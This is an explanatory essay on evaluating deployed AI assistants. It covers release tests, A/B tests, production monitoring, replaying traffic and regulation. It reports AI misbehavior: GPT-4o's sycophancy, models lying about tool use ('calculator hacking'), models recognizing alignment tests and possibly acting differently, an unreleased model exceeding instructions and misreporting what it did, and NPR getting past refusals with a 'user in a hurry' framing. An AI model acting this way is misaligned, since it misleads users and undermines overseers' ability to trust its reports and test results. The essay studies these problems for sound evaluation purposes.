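On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later, the company started to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

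The review included offline tests on fixed datasets, safety tests, hands-on use by expert staff and a small A/B test. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The offline results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

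None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy specifically. The A/B test may even have favored the update, because the update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A model trained on these votes is likely to do well in a comparison that counts them. Adding more users to the test would have measured the model's popularity more precisely without revealing its sycophancy.

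A static test might have caught the sycophancy. Ren and colleagues had already scored models on a sycophancy benchmark in 2024, and OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process after the withdrawal. The failure is therefore better evidence that OpenAI tested too few qualities than that offline tests don't work.

OpenAI also promised to block releases over qualitative doubts, even when the A/B results look good. It does not say how often its experts had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to say how many good releases this policy would delay. But a mistaken release can harm many people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

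Live comparisons also need a great many users to detect rare harms. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives the earlier figure of about 1,500 customers per group for detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in problems solved. To detect that the new assistant sends money to the wrong account in two chats out of 10,000 instead of one, the bank needs about 235,000 customers per group. Many products never get that much traffic. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a company with over 200 internal applications, where teams create and retire the smaller ones before they get enough traffic for a reliable A/B test.

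### Faults in the servers

A deployed system can also get worse while the model stays the same. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- Some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- A wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a user who wrote in English might find Thai characters in the reply.
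- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the software overlook the most probable next word.

The misrouting began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Fewer than 0.0004% of requests to the same model through Google's cloud service were misrouted.

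A benchmark could easily have missed the misrouting. If a tester sent 1,000 questions to the live service, and the model got 80% right on the correct servers and 60% on the wrong ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the expected score by 0.16 points. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points, only slightly more than the 2.5-point margin of error. Some users would see a much larger drop in accuracy, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too.

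Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

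Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and by planning to run them continuously on its production systems. Static tests are well suited to this monitoring. If a bank sends the same questions through its assistant every hour, a lasting drop in the score means something in the system has changed, even if the score poorly predicts how well customers fare.

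### The same model in different products

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse again, this time because of changes to the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that did not affect the API. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning, the second had a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and the third instructed the model to keep replies short.

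The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. The software then deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model kept working but increasingly lost its record of why it had made its choices. The change that introduced the bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A static single-turn benchmark could not have found it, because such a benchmark has no earlier turns or idle periods.

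The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of offline evaluations did find this problem four days after release, when one of them showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

Disputes about test results often depend on the same distinction between a model and a product. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a consulting firm, Dewey Square Group, put voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on the study for NPR, the American public radio network. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes her report, 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained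 an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Anthropic objected that the testers had used its developer interface for part of the work, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had found Claude's answers there comparable to those on the web. This weakens the objection, but their comparison was internal, so outsiders can't tell how similar the answers were. Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* describes an earlier election test that also used developer interfaces. About 50 experts tested five models in early 2024, and the article concedes that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web versions. A bank can avoid this dispute by testing its assistant through the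 same interface its customers use.

NPR also ran its own test and got around most refusals to recommend candidates by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry. Four of the five then provided lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September, or 100 in every million. Estimating total harm requires knowing both how often people ask, which these replies address, and how the chatbots respond, which NPR tested.

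The error rates would also be more informative if they were compared with those of whatever people would use instead. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, makes this argument in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In NPR's test, chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Voters who don't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, which also returns wrong answers.

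### Replaying old conversations

Live evidence normally arrives after release, but a developer can use old traffic to estimate what a new model will do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent traffic, with the conversation up to that point.
2. Discard the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
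3. Have a model judge count how many of the new replies contain each kind of misbehavior.
4. After the release, apply the same judge to real traffic and check the forecasts.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool.

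When a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of difficult prompts did so in only seven. Those prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models had responded badly to them, so they were not typical of its traffic.

The forecasts also correlated strongly with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, so even a forecast of no change might correlate well. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the actual rate than a no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was no better on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer for eight. Replay therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently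 from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that, with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. A bank replaying its own chats should therefore take as much care over its tools and settings as over its choice of messages.

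Tools are hard to replay because an untested agent with access to real accounts could do the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. In tests on programming sessions by OpenAI's staff, a model judge had to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, once the imitator could consult the original session, the project's code and past tool responses. But the judge and the imitator were based on the same model, GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed mistakes that a person would notice.

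The team also excluded chats from business accounts and from people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, along with temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. If a bank built its assistant on the API, the sample would include none of its customers' conversations with that assistant. Replay also covers only one new reply per conversation.

### Benchmarks made from real requests

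Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, but they can use conversations that people agreed to publish. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT.

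On average, the public data predicted the real rates to within a factor of about three. This is surprisingly good for such old conversations, two thirds of which had at most two messages from the user. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior associated with agents, such as lying about tools or completed work. A threefold error is also large for many decisions, since a bank that can tolerate one serious mistake in 10,000 chats may not tolerate three.

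The sample size limits which failures such a test can find. If a failure has a true rate of r, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs about three times in 100,000. A bank with 10,000 saved chats would have the same chance only for failures ten times as common.

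Tsymboi and colleagues built a benchmark from the traffic of T-Tech, a Russian company that was moving its many internal applications onto one model. These applications send huge numbers of nearly identical requests that differ only in a name or a number. A purely random sample would have been full of near-duplicates, and a sample chosen only for variety would have misrepresented which applications people use.

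As a compromise, the team grouped requests that used the same template and sampled each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests contributes ten times as many requests to the sample as one with 100, although it has 100 times the traffic. This gives rare requests more weight than they have in production, so a bank that copied the method would have to reweight the results before using them as a forecast.

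Logs contain users' requests but usually not the correct answers. For sorting and information-extraction tasks, which made up about 63% of the traffic, T-Tech had a language model draft reference answers and then had people check them. The checkers accepted 97.7% of the sorting answers and 85.2% of the extraction answers unchanged. People can overlook mistakes in a plausible draft, so these shares may overstate how many answers were right.

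The scoring method also had to suit the task. When a model judge compared pairs of answers the same way for every request, its chance-corrected agreement with human experts was 0.62 out of 1. Checking answers to factual tasks against reference answers and giving the judge checklists for open-ended tasks raised agreement to 0.85.

On this benchmark, T-Tech's own model scored 69.6, and a model about seven times its size scored 65.8. T-Tech had trained its model partly on the company's own logs, after removing material that overlapped with the benchmark. The result is good evidence that the smaller model suits T-Tech, whose future requests will resemble those logs, but a bank with different requests might do better with the larger model.

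### Models that recognize a test

Another advantage of real requests is that models are less likely to recognize them as a test. Williams and colleagues examined this with GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also automatically checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought its alignment was being tested, or was considering how others would oversee or grade it.

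| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secretly working against instructions | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

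The first column measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, which does not prove that it behaves differently during one. The 26.8% is more worrying because in those cases the model mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test, and those tests examined how it behaves when misconduct could go undetected.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. This awareness can increase during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compares an early and a late version of a model from a single training run, between which the rate of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

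Recognizing a test affects some scores more than others. A model that recognizes Banking77 still has to choose the right label, so recognition gives it little advantage unless it has also memorized the answers. Recognition can more easily distort a test of whether an assistant obeys its rules when nobody is checking, because the model may obey only when it suspects a test. A good result on replayed traffic is therefore stronger evidence that the assistant obeys when unchecked than the same result on an obvious test.

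### Activity and outcomes

Even a complete log of what a system did may not show whether it helped. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

If both percentages applied to the same projects, each release would contain more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code might have improved the software without producing more releases, and some might have been waiting for human review. Either way, a company that measured AI's value by the amount of code would have greatly overestimated the increase in finished products.

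A bank could make the same mistake by counting the chats its assistant closes. If closed chats double but refunds that reach customers rise by a tenth, the assistant has mostly produced more chats. The bank already has the refund records, but it would have to link them to the chats and find a comparison group, as in the controlled trials with developers.

### Incident reports have no denominator

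Incident reports describe failures that someone noticed and thought worth recording. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status report on the Claude faults, lists when the company investigated, found the causes, fixed them and declared the incident over. A bank can learn from such a report which failures to test for and how long a supplier takes to fix them.

It can't show how common a failure is. The number of reports depends on three things:

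Reports = chats × failure rate × share of failures that people report

Suppose a bank receives 20 complaints about its assistant in one month and 40 in the next. If the number of chats rose from 100,000 to 400,000, the failure rate probably fell by half. If it stayed the same but the bank added a complaint button, the failure rate may not have changed. A supplier that publishes many incidents may therefore be less reliable than its rivals, more widely used or more honest.

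The bank's staff can estimate the missing quantities by checking a random sample of chats. If 30 of 3,000 sampled chats contain a serious error, the failure rate is about 1%, regardless of the number of complaints. They need permission to read the chats, and customers who ask to keep theirs private may have different problems from everyone else.

### The case for testing before release

Records of real use can show harm only after somebody has used the system, while tests before release can prevent it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's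 instructions and then misreport what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

Nobody can check the forecast behind this decision, because the model was never released to the public and has no production record. The misbehavior might have been rare in ordinary use. But releasing the model would have been a poor way to find out, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did could empty a bank account before anyone noticed a pattern in the logs.

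Bad results on pre-release tests may also be more trustworthy than good ones. If a model sometimes behaves better when it recognizes a test, good results may overstate how well it behaves in use, but this effect would not explain bad results.

The two kinds of evidence work best together. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, OpenAI's post about the replay method, says that the method does not replace traditional evaluations and that safety evaluations should include forecasts that are checked after release. A bank could do this without special software by recording the error rate it expects before each release and comparing it with the actual rate a month later.

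### Official guidance and duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has voluntary guidance on both kinds of evidence. In its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), NIST asks testers to decide what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark, and to report the uncertainty in their results. NIST also warns evaluators about loopholes in benchmark tasks, since models may learn during training to satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task properly.

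NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organizations measure a system under conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and keep monitoring it in production. The monitoring plan should include ways to collect users' feedback, let people appeal decisions and respond to incidents. NIST's ARIA program includes tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and field tests in which people use an AI application under realistic conditions.

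The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring, mainly of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner in the most serious cases. Organizations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

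An amendment to the EU's AI law postponed companies' duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An assistant that only answers questions about cards and payments would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses customers' creditworthiness would.
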